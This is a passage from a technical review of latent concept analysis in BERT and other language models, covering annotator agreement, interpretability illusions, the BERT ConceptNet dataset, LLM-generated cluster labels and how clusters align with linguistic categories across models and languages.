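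The other example is the name *Musa* in "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". Dalvi and colleagues say that BERT placed *Musa* in a cluster of names from the Arab region, although the sentence doesn't state where the person comes from.

The names belong to players for the Russian football club CSKA Moscow. FBref's *Rostov vs. CSKA Moscow Match Report* (2018) shows Ahmed Musa playing alongside Alan Dzagoev that April. The sentence comes from 2018 news, so it almost certainly refers to this Musa, who is Nigerian and not from the Arab region. Musa is the Arabic form of Moses and a common name among Muslims in many countries, including Nigeria. The annotators' labels include both "Arab" and "Muslim name", and it is unclear which this cluster received. If it was "Muslim name", the name fits the cluster and only the paper's description is mistaken. If it was "Arab", either BERT's grouping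 or the annotators' label implies the wrong origin for the player.

In either case, the example supports Dalvi and colleagues' main point that the name affected the vector more than its context did. The other names in the sentence belong to Russian footballers, so a vector that depended mainly on context should have been close to theirs.

Dalvi and colleagues argue that using such concepts in predictions raises fairness concerns, and that a system for assessing loan applications should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test any such system. The clusters show that BERT's vectors contain associations with gender and origin, but not that a loan classifier built on BERT would use them. Testing that would require submitting the same application under different names and comparing the decisions.

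Even if annotators found no gender clusters, information about gender could be spread across many clusters, as a small but consistent difference between vectors, and still affect a decision. Alam and colleagues present their software as a way for annotators to mark bias in a model, but annotators can only mark associations in its vectors. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes a similar point about newer models, arguing that researchers can claim to have found a human concept in a model only if a feature takes on the concept's functional role, rather than merely occurring alongside it.

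### How far the annotators agreed

Dalvi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share one would expect by chance. The correction matters because most clusters received a "yes". Two people who each said "yes" to 87.1% of clusters at random would agree 0.871² + 0.129² = 77.5% of the time. The observed agreement on the first question was 91.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.63, close to the reported figure. The scale that Dalvi and colleagues cite calls values above 0.6 "substantial".

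However, these figures compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, not with the other annotators. This makes agreement look higher, because the annotators' own answers went into the consolidated one.

If the consolidated answer is a majority vote and each of three annotators is outvoted on 8 of 100 clusters, each annotator matches the consolidated answer on 92 clusters, for a kappa of about 0.64. But any two annotators disagree on 16 clusters, the 8 where the first was outvoted and the 8 where the second was. They match on only 84, for a kappa of about 0.29, which is "fair" on the same scale, two levels below "substantial".

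Dalvi and colleagues don't explain how they consolidated the answers. If they sometimes overruled two annotators who agreed with each other, the real agreement may be higher than this example suggests. QCRI offers the raw annotations for download, so it should be possible to calculate the agreement directly.

The kappa for the second question is also difficult to reproduce. The average agreement was 82.1%. If 75.9% of the answers were "yes", as they were for the 187 pairs, kappa should be about 0.51. Including all 279 clusters and counting the 92 without a sibling as not "yes" gives 0.64. The paper doesn't say how kappa was calculated, but this may be what happened. If so, agreement on real pairs was lower than reported.

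Low agreement on individual clusters would be a bigger problem for claims about particular clusters than for the overall share of meaningful clusters, where errors in both directions can cancel out. Kappa also measures agreement only on the yes-or-no answers. If two annotators agreed that a cluster was meaningful but one called it "seafood" and the other "sea animals", that would still count as full agreement in the reported figures.

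### Would random words have passed?

Dalvi and colleagues do not report showing the annotators random groups of words, so the 87.1% has no baseline. People are good at finding patterns, and these annotators had a long list of labels to choose from.

A related study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), did include such a control. The researchers showed people sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for one neuron, the paper's term for one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer vector. Others contained the sentences with the highest values for a random direction, which is a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers. The rest contained ten random sentences from the same source.

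| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. The annotators differed a great deal in how readily they found patterns. A set could have more than one pattern, and the most cautious annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while the most generous reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

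These rates don't carry over directly to word clusters. Finding a common property should be much harder in about 200 random tokens than in ten sentences, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 243 meaningful clusters. Chance could explain some of the looser ones, particularly since the annotators had no rule about how many words had to fit.

A more demanding control would use an untrained BERT with random weights. Its vectors would still partly reflect spelling, because some words would share pieces, so people might find clusters of words ending in *-ly* in a model that has learned nothing. They should not find a cluster of *salmon*, *oyster* and *squid*, which have no obvious spelling in common. Clusters based on meaning are therefore better evidence of what BERT learned than clusters based on form.

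Experiments on newer models give conflicting results about how much an untrained network can produce. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Automatically generated explanations of those directions scored similarly for trained models and models with randomised weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful groups of words in individual dimensions. In untrained versions of two models, it found no features out of 200. In a third, it found one, with the words *widely*, *itched*, *installed*, *EqualTo* and *adding*, which have nothing evident in common.

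The methods may explain the disagreement, since an automatic score can be high for a trivial pattern. Neither study included human judgments of clusters of BERT's vectors, which would be the most important control here.

Besides testing the model with random weights, one can test the annotation task itself. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of vision models, examines a task in which people see images that strongly activate a feature and then pick the new image that matches. As a control, the researchers replaced the helpful images with ones that carry little or no information about the feature. If the task measures only understanding of the feature, people should then be right 50% of the time. A similar control for word clusters could pair the right words with sentences taken from elsewhere. If annotators still labelled decimals as percentages or sums of money, they would be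 relying on something other than context.

### An interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main finding was that the pattern people see in a neuron's highest-scoring sentences can depend on the source of the text. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT-base and took one vector per sentence, at the marker BERT adds to the start of each text. For neuron 221, the sentences with the highest values looked consistent within each source but had little in common across sources.

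- In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
- In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described historical events.
- In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

Someone who used only the Quora questions might have concluded that neuron 221 detects songs. Across the four sources, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The random directions were as easy to interpret as the neurons (see the table), so a clear pattern is not evidence that a particular neuron has a special role.

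Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different part of the space for each source. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector with high accuracy. Second, nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings, so whichever region lies at the far end of a direction will look coherent. As evidence, they found that the top sentences for interpretable directions resembled sets of close neighbours more than those for uninterpretable directions did. The difference was statistically significant, but the measured overlap was small in both cases (0.026 and 0.010, where 1 is complete overlap). Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

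Some directions do have a stable relation to certain words, but most relations that appear in one source don't hold in all four. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single source, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

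*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) comes closest to a reply, though it limits the scope of the original finding and doesn't dispute it. It argues that its own results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one particular next word and takes its examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

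*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) extends the warning to simplified versions of a network. A separate, better-known dispute about "interpretability illusions" concerns a method that replaces part of a model's internal vector to see what changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) criticises the method. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. Neither argument settles whether patterns in BERT hold across different texts.

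Latent concepts are less exposed to the illusion than single neurons. A cluster contains all the sampled tokens in one region, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at ten sentences at the far end of a direction. They also distinguish concepts that have a direction from "local" ones that appear only as clusters. Their second explanation relies on nearby vectors having similar meanings, which Dalvi and colleagues' method also needs. But Bolukbasi and colleagues left vectors for individual words to future work. Dalvi and colleagues annotated clusters from news alone, so their labels could describe what a region of BERT's space contains in news rather than in general.

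Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that methods which remove bias by identifying a direction for an unwanted association could have unintended effects on sentence models unless researchers check the direction on several datasets. For example, a direction for "origin" derived from names in match reports might correspond to something else in loan applications.

Clustering words from a wider range of texts could settle how some clusters should be labelled. In news, *salmon*, *oyster* and *squid* may appear mostly in stories about restaurants and fishing. If biology texts were added and these words then clustered with *whale* and *jellyfish*, that would support the label "sea animals". If they clustered with *beef* and *noodles* instead, "seafood" would be the better label.

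## Labelling clusters with classifiers and language models

The hand annotation covered 279 clusters from one layer of one model. Dalvi and colleagues extended it by training a classifier to find more words for the concepts that people had already named, which produced BERT ConceptNet (BCN), a dataset of about a million labelled words. Other researchers later used large language models instead of people to name the clusters. Both methods take much less human work than annotation by hand, but nobody has checked most of the labels they produce.

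### Building BERT ConceptNet

The classifier was a logistic regression, which Dalvi and colleagues adopted after the nearest-mean rule proved inaccurate. The clusters' irregular shapes may not be the whole explanation for that failure, because both methods separate any two clusters with a flat boundary. A token at x is closer to the mean of cluster A than to the mean of cluster B when

2(m_A − m_B) · x > ‖m_A‖² − ‖m_B‖²,

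which is a flat boundary halfway between the means. Logistic regression also draws flat boundaries, but it learns their position and angle from examples.

Suppose cluster A stretches from 0 to 8 on a line, with its mean at 4, and cluster B from 10 to 11, with its mean at 10.5. The halfway point between the means is 7.25, so the nearest-mean rule assigns a token at 8 to B. Logistic regression can put the boundary at 9 and get every token right. Unequal cluster widths could therefore by themselves explain why the nearest-mean rule did worse.

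The classifier computes a score s for each cluster, by weighting and adding the 768 numbers in the token's vector, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^s_k / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_K).

The classifier assigns the token to the cluster with the highest probability. Dalvi and colleagues trained it on 90% of the data and measured 75% precision on the rest. They describe the remaining 10% as held-out clusters, but they presumably held out tokens, since a classifier can't assign anything to a cluster that wasn't in its training data.

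To improve precision, they kept an assignment only if its probability was at least 0.97. They ran the classifier on 2 million unused sentences from the same news collection and obtained 997,195 labelled words. If those sentences were as long as the ones in the clustering sample, roughly 2.5% of about 40 million tokens received a label.

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards some good assignments, and suggest using more text to compensate. More text restores the number of examples but not their variety. A word on the edge of a concept will usually score below 0.97 however much text the classifier processes, so BCN probably over-represents typical members.

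QCRI's web page for the dataset has examples of these missing labels. In "Former NBA player Hickson facing armed robbery charge in August", only *NBA* and *August* have labels. In another sentence, *Emirates* and *Arsenal* are labelled as British sport, but *Wenger*, the name of Arsenal's manager, has no label. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a word lies outside a concept, and anyone who uses unlabelled words as counterexamples will include some members of the concept by mistake.

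### The noise that remains

Dalvi and colleagues don't report the precision after applying the threshold. If the probabilities were accurate, at most 3% of the labels, or about 30,000, would be wrong. But the classifier has 768 weights for each cluster and, on average, only about 210 tokens to learn them from, so it can fit its training data almost perfectly and become overconfident about new words.

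New sentences also contain many words that belong to none of the named clusters, including the closed-class words that the researchers dropped before clustering. According to the paper, they trained the classifier on the hand-annotated clusters. If they used only those, the classifier had no "none of these" option, and only the threshold could prevent it from assigning such words to a concept. However, the accompanying algorithm seems to use all the cluster numbers, in which case the classifier could assign some of these words to unnamed clusters.

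A classifier can assign a token to the right cluster and still give it the wrong label, because every token gets the label of its cluster. *Jaws* is in a cluster labelled "land animal", so a classifier that correctly assigns every new occurrence of *Jaws* to that cluster will label them all as land animals.

The groups also differ greatly in size and variety.

| Group in BCN | Labelled tokens | Word types |
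|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ending in *-ly* (largest group) | 75,166 | 1,089 |
| Months of the year | 16,041 | 37 |
| Names related to Brazil | 3,524 | 50 |
| Muslim names | 2,748 | 106 |
| Rugby teams | 223 | 9 |

The paper reports an average of 5,731 tokens per label, but the smallest group has 114 tokens from five word types. A probe could learn such a group by memorising those five words. Researchers who use BCN should therefore put different words in the training and test sets, not just different sentences. QCRI has since released a larger version with 1.7 million labelled tokens and 219 concepts.

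### The neuron experiment

Dalvi and colleagues used BCN to look for neurons (individual numbers in BERT's vectors) that represent a fine-grained concept, Muslim names. They compared it with "person", a category in a standard set of 73 semantic tags. For each, they used Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which trains a linear probe, ranks the neurons by their weights and looks for the smallest set that is enough to recognise the category. This set had 19 neurons for Muslim names and 74 for "person". They conclude that BCN can be used to find neurons specialised for very specific aspects of language.

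The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two categories came from different datasets. For "person", the researchers used the standard training and test sets of the semantic-tagging corpus, with 36,928 training sentences. For Muslim names, they took the 2,748 tokens in BCN, added an equal number of randomly chosen counterexamples, and split the total 80/10/10 into training, development and test sets.

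Several of these differences make the second task easier. The 2,748 tokens come from only 106 names, an average of 26 occurrences each, so a random split will put most names in both the training and the test data, and the probe can do well by recognising names it was trained on. If most of the counterexamples were adverbs, numbers and common nouns, a probe could also succeed by detecting names in general, without separating Muslim names from others.

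The way BCN was built creates a more serious problem. A token is in BCN only if a linear classifier assigned it to a cluster with at least 97% confidence, a filter the semantic-tagging corpus did not have. The experiment then measures how many neurons another linear classifier needs to recognise BCN's tokens. The threshold had already removed the hard cases, so one would expect a small number whether or not BERT has specialised neurons for these names.

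A fairer test would draw both categories from BCN, with the same number of tokens and word types, and use other personal names as the counterexamples for Muslim names. If 19 neurons were still enough in that test, the case for specialised neurons would be much stronger. Dalvi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is best read as an example of how one might use the dataset.

### From annotation software to ChatGPT

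ConceptX, the annotation platform that Alam and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, automates part of the labelling. It compares each cluster with existing categories, such as parts of speech and WordNet classes, and labels those that match. People then name the rest, including the clusters that made the method interesting, which don't fit any existing category. Alam and colleagues also applied the platform to models trained for sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection.

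Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, clustered word vectors in the same way and asked ChatGPT for a short label for each cluster. The prompt was zero-shot (it contained no worked examples) and listed the cluster's words without the sentences they came from.

Human evaluators judged 90.7% of the labels acceptable, and 75.1% of those, or about 68% of all labels, accurate as well. Their agreement on accuracy was only "fair" on the scale that Dalvi and colleagues used, with a kappa that the paper gives as 0.34 in a table and 0.31 in the text. Accurate labels are evidently hard to distinguish from merely acceptable ones.

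Mousi and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's labels with the human ones in BCN, and concluded that ChatGPT's were accurate and semantically richer. They may be richer partly because ChatGPT could write a phrase, while BCN's annotators filled in a hierarchy such as *semantic:animal:sea_animal*.

Leaving out the sentences saves money but discards the evidence for the finest distinctions. BERT's final layer separates decimals in percentages from decimals in sums of money, but a bare list such as *9.6*, *2.4*, *3.1* could come from either cluster. The obvious label, "decimal numbers", would fit both clusters without distinguishing them.

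ChatGPT also labelled 21 of 26 clusters that the BERT annotators had found uninterpretable. It may have found patterns that the annotators missed, since it can recognise more surnames, medicines and minor football clubs than they can. But it may also have labelled clusters that have no real pattern, because chatbots usually give a label when asked for one. Giving ChatGPT random lists of words from the same news sample would help show which explanation is right. If it gave confident labels to most of those lists too, the 21 labels would be little evidence that the clusters are meaningful.

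The low cost allowed Mousi and colleagues to release 39,000 labelled concepts, about 140 times the number of clusters that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators examined. If 9.3% of these labels were unacceptable, as in the evaluated sample, around 3,600 would be wrong. That may be tolerable for counting broad types of concept, but a researcher interested in one cluster still has to read the cluster itself.

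### GPT-4o and clusters of code

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the approach to models of computer code, using K-means to form the clusters. Senior computer science students with Java experience labelled 500 clusters by hand. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label clusters and compared its labels with the students'.

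The first prompts often left out the surrounding code. In one case, GPT-4o labelled the symbol `<` as "Opening Bracket" when it marked a type constraint. The revised prompt included lines of code, worked examples from earlier clusters and instructions about common mistakes. The model had to return a short label, three to five semantic tags and a description of one or two sentences.

With the revised prompt, 95.8% of the labels were rated acceptable. GPT-4o's syntactic labels, which name a token's grammatical role in the code, were rated better than the human ones in 38.4% of cases. Its semantic tags, which describe what the code does, were rated better in 83.2% of cases.

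A single expert gave all these ratings, so agreement between raters could not be measured. The questions also identified which labels came from GPT-4o, and one asked whether the new prompt had fixed a previously unacceptable label. The researchers had improved the prompt by studying its errors, apparently on some of the same clusters, which would make the final score optimistic. The 38.4% does not show how often the expert thought the human syntactic label was better, because the expert could also answer "same". It is also unclear which model produced the labels, because the evaluation concerns GPT-4o but the experimental settings name Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash as the annotator.

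The revised prompt itself contains a partial label. One of its worked examples is a cluster containing the dot, with the label "Method Invocation Operator" and four lines of Java. Of the eight dots in those lines, four call a method, as in `date.getTime()`, and four only access a member, as in `FieldMetaData.Decimal`. The description below the label mentions both uses, but the label covers only method calls, though it would seem sensible to a reader who saw nothing else.

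### What a fluent label proves

A label can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose 130 of a cluster's 210 tokens are soccer players' surnames and the other 80 are politicians' surnames. The label "soccer players" fits only 62% of the tokens. "Surnames" fits all of them, but it also fits many other clusters, so it doesn't explain why these tokens are grouped together. An evaluator who skims the most frequent words might accept either label.

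How researchers choose the evidence can make this worse. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), the open model Mistral-Small-24B names each cluster from up to 20 of its most frequent tokens, four contexts and the ten most frequent next-word predictions, so rare members have no influence on the name. The paper sensibly treats the labels as "hypotheses for inspection" and keeps them out of the measures it uses to discover concepts, although some of its later summaries depend on them.

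*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) has a language model describe how a cluster relates to a particular word or sentence. The model must say whether there is any common relation and then summarise "the most prominent" one, which makes it harder to answer that there is none. It could also describe the same cluster differently for different sentences, with each description plausible on its own.

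*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tags training text with over 33,000 concepts, and includes a study with people to check that the concepts are "human-meaningful rather than merely LLM-fluent". But a concept such as "soccer players" can be meaningful to people and still be the wrong label for a cluster.

A stricter test would check whether someone can use the label to predict which tokens belong to the cluster. One would label the cluster from some of its tokens, then mix the rest with tokens from its sibling cluster and ask a second judge, who sees only the label, to sort them. The judge would leave out members if the label were too narrow and include tokens from the sibling if it were too broad. In their evaluations, Mousi and colleagues, like Sharma and colleagues, asked for opinions of the labels instead.

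### Scoring automatic labels

Research on sparse autoencoders has developed tests of this kind. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, cites Dalvi and colleagues' definition of a concept alongside this newer work, and the evaluation problem is much the same. A language model describes a feature (one of the autoencoder's learned directions) from text that activates it strongly, and a second model uses the description to make predictions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions:

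- In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token.
- In detection, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it judges which tokens within a passage fit the description.

The paper finds that these scores vary mainly because of choices in the evaluation pipeline, so a score of 0.8 from one study may not be comparable with 0.8 from another.

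Even a high score may depend little on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the passages where a feature was active, its strongest response was at the central token, because the software had centred the passage on that response. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the description.

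Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the original tests had marked. Under a more cautious assumption about the negative examples, the rule scored 0.880, and its advantage over the language models was no longer statistically clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, which doesn't depend on that assumption, scored 0.969. So a rule could pass the tests without the description, whether or not the language models took the shortcut. In the few cases that could show whether the language models relied on the central position, Chen found no sign that they did.

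Descriptions helped once Chen removed the clue by cutting passages at random points. In the simulation test, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.331 when it read the right description, and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions contained information about the features, but far from enough to predict a feature's behaviour precisely.

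Shuffling labels between clusters would be an easy control for word clusters as well. If judges could sort a cluster's tokens almost as well with another cluster's label, they would be relying on something other than the label, such as capital letters. The choice of outsiders is just as important. Judges hardly need the label to pick *salmon* and *oyster* out of a list of surnames, but separating them from *leopard* and *cobra* tests whether "sea animals" is right.

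*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids labels. One of its methods is intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the example that does not belong with the others. Applied to word clusters, this would test whether a cluster is coherent separately from whether its label is right, which a label evaluation tests together. If judges can spot the intruder but can't sort tokens using the label, the cluster is coherent and only its label is wrong. If they can't spot the intruder either, a better label is unlikely to help.

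## How the clusters compare with grammatical and dictionary categories

Labels from people or language models depend partly on who gives them. A more mechanical test compares each cluster with categories that linguists, dictionary makers and psychologists had already defined, such as plural nouns or words for food. In BERT's final layer, Dalvi and colleagues found that parts of speech matched the most clusters, about 30%. Across the layers of seven models, Sajjad and colleagues found that between 44% and 72% of clusters matched at least one category. The highest figures are partly due to how some models split words into pieces, and a low figure doesn't mean that a model hasn't learned the categories.

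### When a cluster matches a category

A cluster aligns with a category if enough of its members belong to that category:

(members of the cluster that belong to the category) / (all members of the cluster) ≥ θ.

Both teams set the threshold θ at 90%. If 19 of a cluster's 20 word types are adjectives, the share is 19/20 = 95%, so the cluster aligns with "adjective". With 17 adjectives, the share would be 85%, and the cluster would count as unmatched, just like a cluster with no adjectives. Later code by some of the same researchers, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani's *Latent Concept Analysis* (2024), uses a threshold of 95%, which the first example exactly meets.

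The ConceptX paper prints a different formula. It divides by J, the number of words in the category, instead of the number in the cluster. The formula is the same in Sajjad and colleagues' preprint and in the published conference version. Suppose the sample contains 3,000 adjectives and the seven days of the week. The two formulas then give opposite answers for these clusters:

| Cluster | Share of the cluster | Share of the category |
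|---|---|---|
| 19 adjectives and one other word | 95% (match) | 0.6% (no match) |
| The seven days of the week and 193 other words | 3.5% (no match) | 100% (match) |

The J in the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake for I, the cluster's size, which the main text defines but the formula never uses. The paper's appendices also describe the threshold as a share of the words in the cluster. The published results are very unlikely to have come from the formula as printed, because a cluster would need to contain 2,700 of the 3,000 adjectives to match, and the average cluster in this study had about 250 tokens.

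The two papers also count different units: Dalvi and colleagues describe a share of the cluster's tokens, while Sajjad and colleagues' formula counts distinct words. If the 19 adjectives in the example occur once each and the other word occurs ten times, adjectives make up 95% of the distinct words but only 19/29 = 66% of the tokens. The cluster would then match under Sajjad and colleagues' definition but not under Dalvi and colleagues'.

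Dividing by the cluster's size gives the share of the cluster that belongs to a category, but not the share of the category that the cluster contains. Adjectives could be scattered over a hundred clusters that all match, so the match rate can't show whether BERT groups a category's words together.

### The categories and BERT's final layer

Dalvi and colleagues compared the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer with ten sets of categories.

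| Set of categories | What it marks | Clusters matched |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | nouns, verbs and so on, with separate tags for forms such as plural nouns and past-tense verbs | 297 |
| Casing | a capital first letter, or capitals throughout | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 73 classes of meaning, such as person, colour or day of the week | 96 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 descriptions of how a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
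| Chunks | whether a word begins or continues a short phrase, such as a noun phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | broad dictionary classes, such as food or plants | 39 |
| First word | whether a word opens its sentence | 35 |
| Letter sequences | two or more letters in a row that the words share, such as *ace* | 20 |
| LIWC | psychologists' word lists, such as religion or the body | 15 |
| Suffixes | a shared ending, such as *-ed* | 5 |

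Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) puts much of a sentence's structure into the tags of its words. In the phrase "in the US", the tag for *in* shows that the word combines with a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase.

The researchers read casing, position and spelling directly from the text, and looked words up in WordNet and LIWC. For the other four sets, they trained BERT-based classifiers on hand-tagged sentences and used them to tag the news text.

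One cluster can match several sets, so the table's total of 886 matches doesn't mean that 88.6% of the clusters matched something. A cluster of German surnames, for example, could match "proper noun", "capital first letter" and "person". Casing and parts of speech probably overlap heavily. Sajjad and colleagues report that over 98% of the clusters that matched casing in their own study consisted of named entities. If that were also true here, names could account for more than 220 of the 297 part-of-speech matches, leaving only about 70 for verbs, adjectives, numbers and common nouns.

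Casing matches are also weak evidence that BERT uses capital letters. One of the models Sajjad and colleagues studied, BERT-uncased, converts all text to lower case before processing it. Between 7% and 11% of clusters in their study matched casing, a range that appears to include this model. Since BERT-uncased never receives a capital letter, its clusters can match only because it groups names together and names are capitalised in the original text.

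Dalvi and colleagues then merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, which raised the share of clusters that matched a tag from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT learned coarser categories than the standard tags. For example, a cluster with *walked*, *walking* and *walks* matches no single verb-form tag but does match the coarse tag "verb".

Merging tags can never lower the number of matches, because every cluster of plural nouns is also a cluster of nouns. Some rise was therefore likely whatever BERT had learned, but the size of the rise is more informative. About 200 clusters mix forms of one broad part of speech and contain almost nothing else, which suggests that BERT's final layer separates nouns, verbs and adjectives more clearly than it separates, for example, past and present tense.

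### Seven models compared

Sajjad and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on seven models with 12 layers each. Apart from the two versions of BERT, they used:

- RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more training data
- ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer
- XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders
- mBERT and XLM-R, which were the multilingual models, each trained on about 100 languages.

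The table shows the percentage of clusters that matched, averaged over each model's layers. The coarse columns use merged part-of-speech tags, and the coarse "any category" column also uses merged semantic tags.

| Model | Any category | Any category, coarse | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 |
| BERT-cased | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 |
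| BERT-uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 |
| mBERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 |

According to the paper's text, BERT-uncased gains the most from coarse tags, at 17 points. But its tables show a gain of 13.2 points for BERT-uncased and the largest gain, 14.3 points, for BERT-cased.

Only 13% of BERT-cased's clusters match a part of speech here, compared with 30% in Dalvi and colleagues' study of the same model. One reason is that 13% is an average over layers, and the lower layers have fewer grammatical clusters. Another is that the rare words in Dalvi and colleagues' sample probably included more names, and a cluster of names easily matches "proper noun". Because the two studies differ in both respects, their results can't show how much each difference matters.

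A model with a lower match rate can still perform better on language tasks. XLNet has the lowest rate in the table, but Sajjad and colleagues point out that it does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

### Why the multilingual models match more

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages leads a model to learn more linguistic properties because the task is harder. They make a similar suggestion about BERT-uncased, which is trained on text without capital letters and matches slightly more grammatical categories than BERT-cased. They describe this as speculation, and the two versions of BERT differ by only three points on parts of speech. A difference that small could arise by chance between two training runs, and ruling that out would require several runs of each model.

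Word splitting explains part of the multilingual result. A model for 100 languages shares one vocabulary of word pieces among them, so it has fewer whole English words and splits English text into more, shorter pieces. On the researchers' data, mBERT produced 13% more pieces than BERT-cased. Pieces shared between words lead to clusters based on spelling, especially in the lower layers.

The suffix matches fit this explanation, since 25% of XLM-R's clusters matched a suffix, compared with 1% of BERT-cased's. The highest rate for letter sequences in general, which include suffixes, was 48%. If that figure is also for XLM-R, which seems likely, only about 24% of its clusters matched some category without also sharing a letter sequence, a third of the 72.4% that matched any category.

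Spelling can also produce grammatical matches indirectly. Most words ending in *-ly* are adverbs, so a cluster that formed because its words share that ending may also match the category "adverb".

But splitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In mBERT's best layer for parts of speech, 38.9% of clusters matched, about 18 percentage points more than in BERT-uncased. Grammatical matches generally peak in the higher layers, where spelling-based clusters are less common, so this gap is better evidence for Sajjad and colleagues' hypothesis than the overall rates. The multilingual models weren't ahead on everything. In the best layer for LIWC, 65 of mBERT's clusters matched, compared with 186 of BERT-uncased's.

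A more direct test would be to cluster only words that neither model splits. If mBERT still had many more grammatical clusters, word splitting could not be the reason.

### Concepts shared across languages

These comparisons used English news text, so they don't show whether a multilingual model groups a German word with its English counterpart. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea of alignment to answer this in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*. They studied mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 (a multilingual model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it), using translated sentences in English and four other languages. They formed 600 clusters with K-means, which needs less memory than hierarchical clustering.

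For their first measure, the researchers clustered each language separately. They counted a German cluster as aligned with an English one if at least 80% of its word types had any of their ten most likely translations in the English cluster. To avoid trivial matches, they required more than five word types per cluster and left out pairs of clusters whose sizes differed by more than 40%.

Matching clusters across languages is a stricter test than matching single words, because a word's neighbours in one language must also correspond to its translation's neighbours in the other. For German and English, the highest match rate was 42% of clusters, in a version of mBERT fine-tuned to recognise names. In mT5 before fine-tuning, the rate was at most 20% in the encoder and under 3% in the decoder.

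The second measure clusters the languages together and takes the share of clusters in which at least two languages each supply 30% or more of the words. This share peaked at around 50% in most settings. In mT5's decoder, it reached about 80% for French and English but only about 25% for Arabic and English.

Mousi and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the languages are related. But German overlapped with English less than French did, although English and German are both Germanic languages. The researchers suggest that differences in word order may be responsible. Shared spelling is at least as plausible, since English has borrowed thousands of words from French, while Arabic has a different script. One of the overlapping clusters consisted of German and English words that contain *olog* but need not have similar meanings. The decoder's clusters overlapped a great deal, but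 almost none aligned by translation, at least between German and English, which suggests that many of its mixed clusters had little to do with meaning.

*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) tested ten newer large language models in six languages, and its results support the broader idea that languages share structure. In the larger models, a linear mapping could take the vectors for concepts in one language to those for the same concepts in another. The mapping worked better for abstract concepts than for physical ones, and better between languages with similar structures.

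*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each been trained on a single language, so shared parameters can't explain any similarity between them. It measured how similarly two models arrange the vectors of matching words, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. English and French scored 0.83 in the final layer, and English and Arabic scored 0.60. When the word pairs were shuffled to show how much similarity to expect from unrelated words, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.21.

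### The clusters that match nothing

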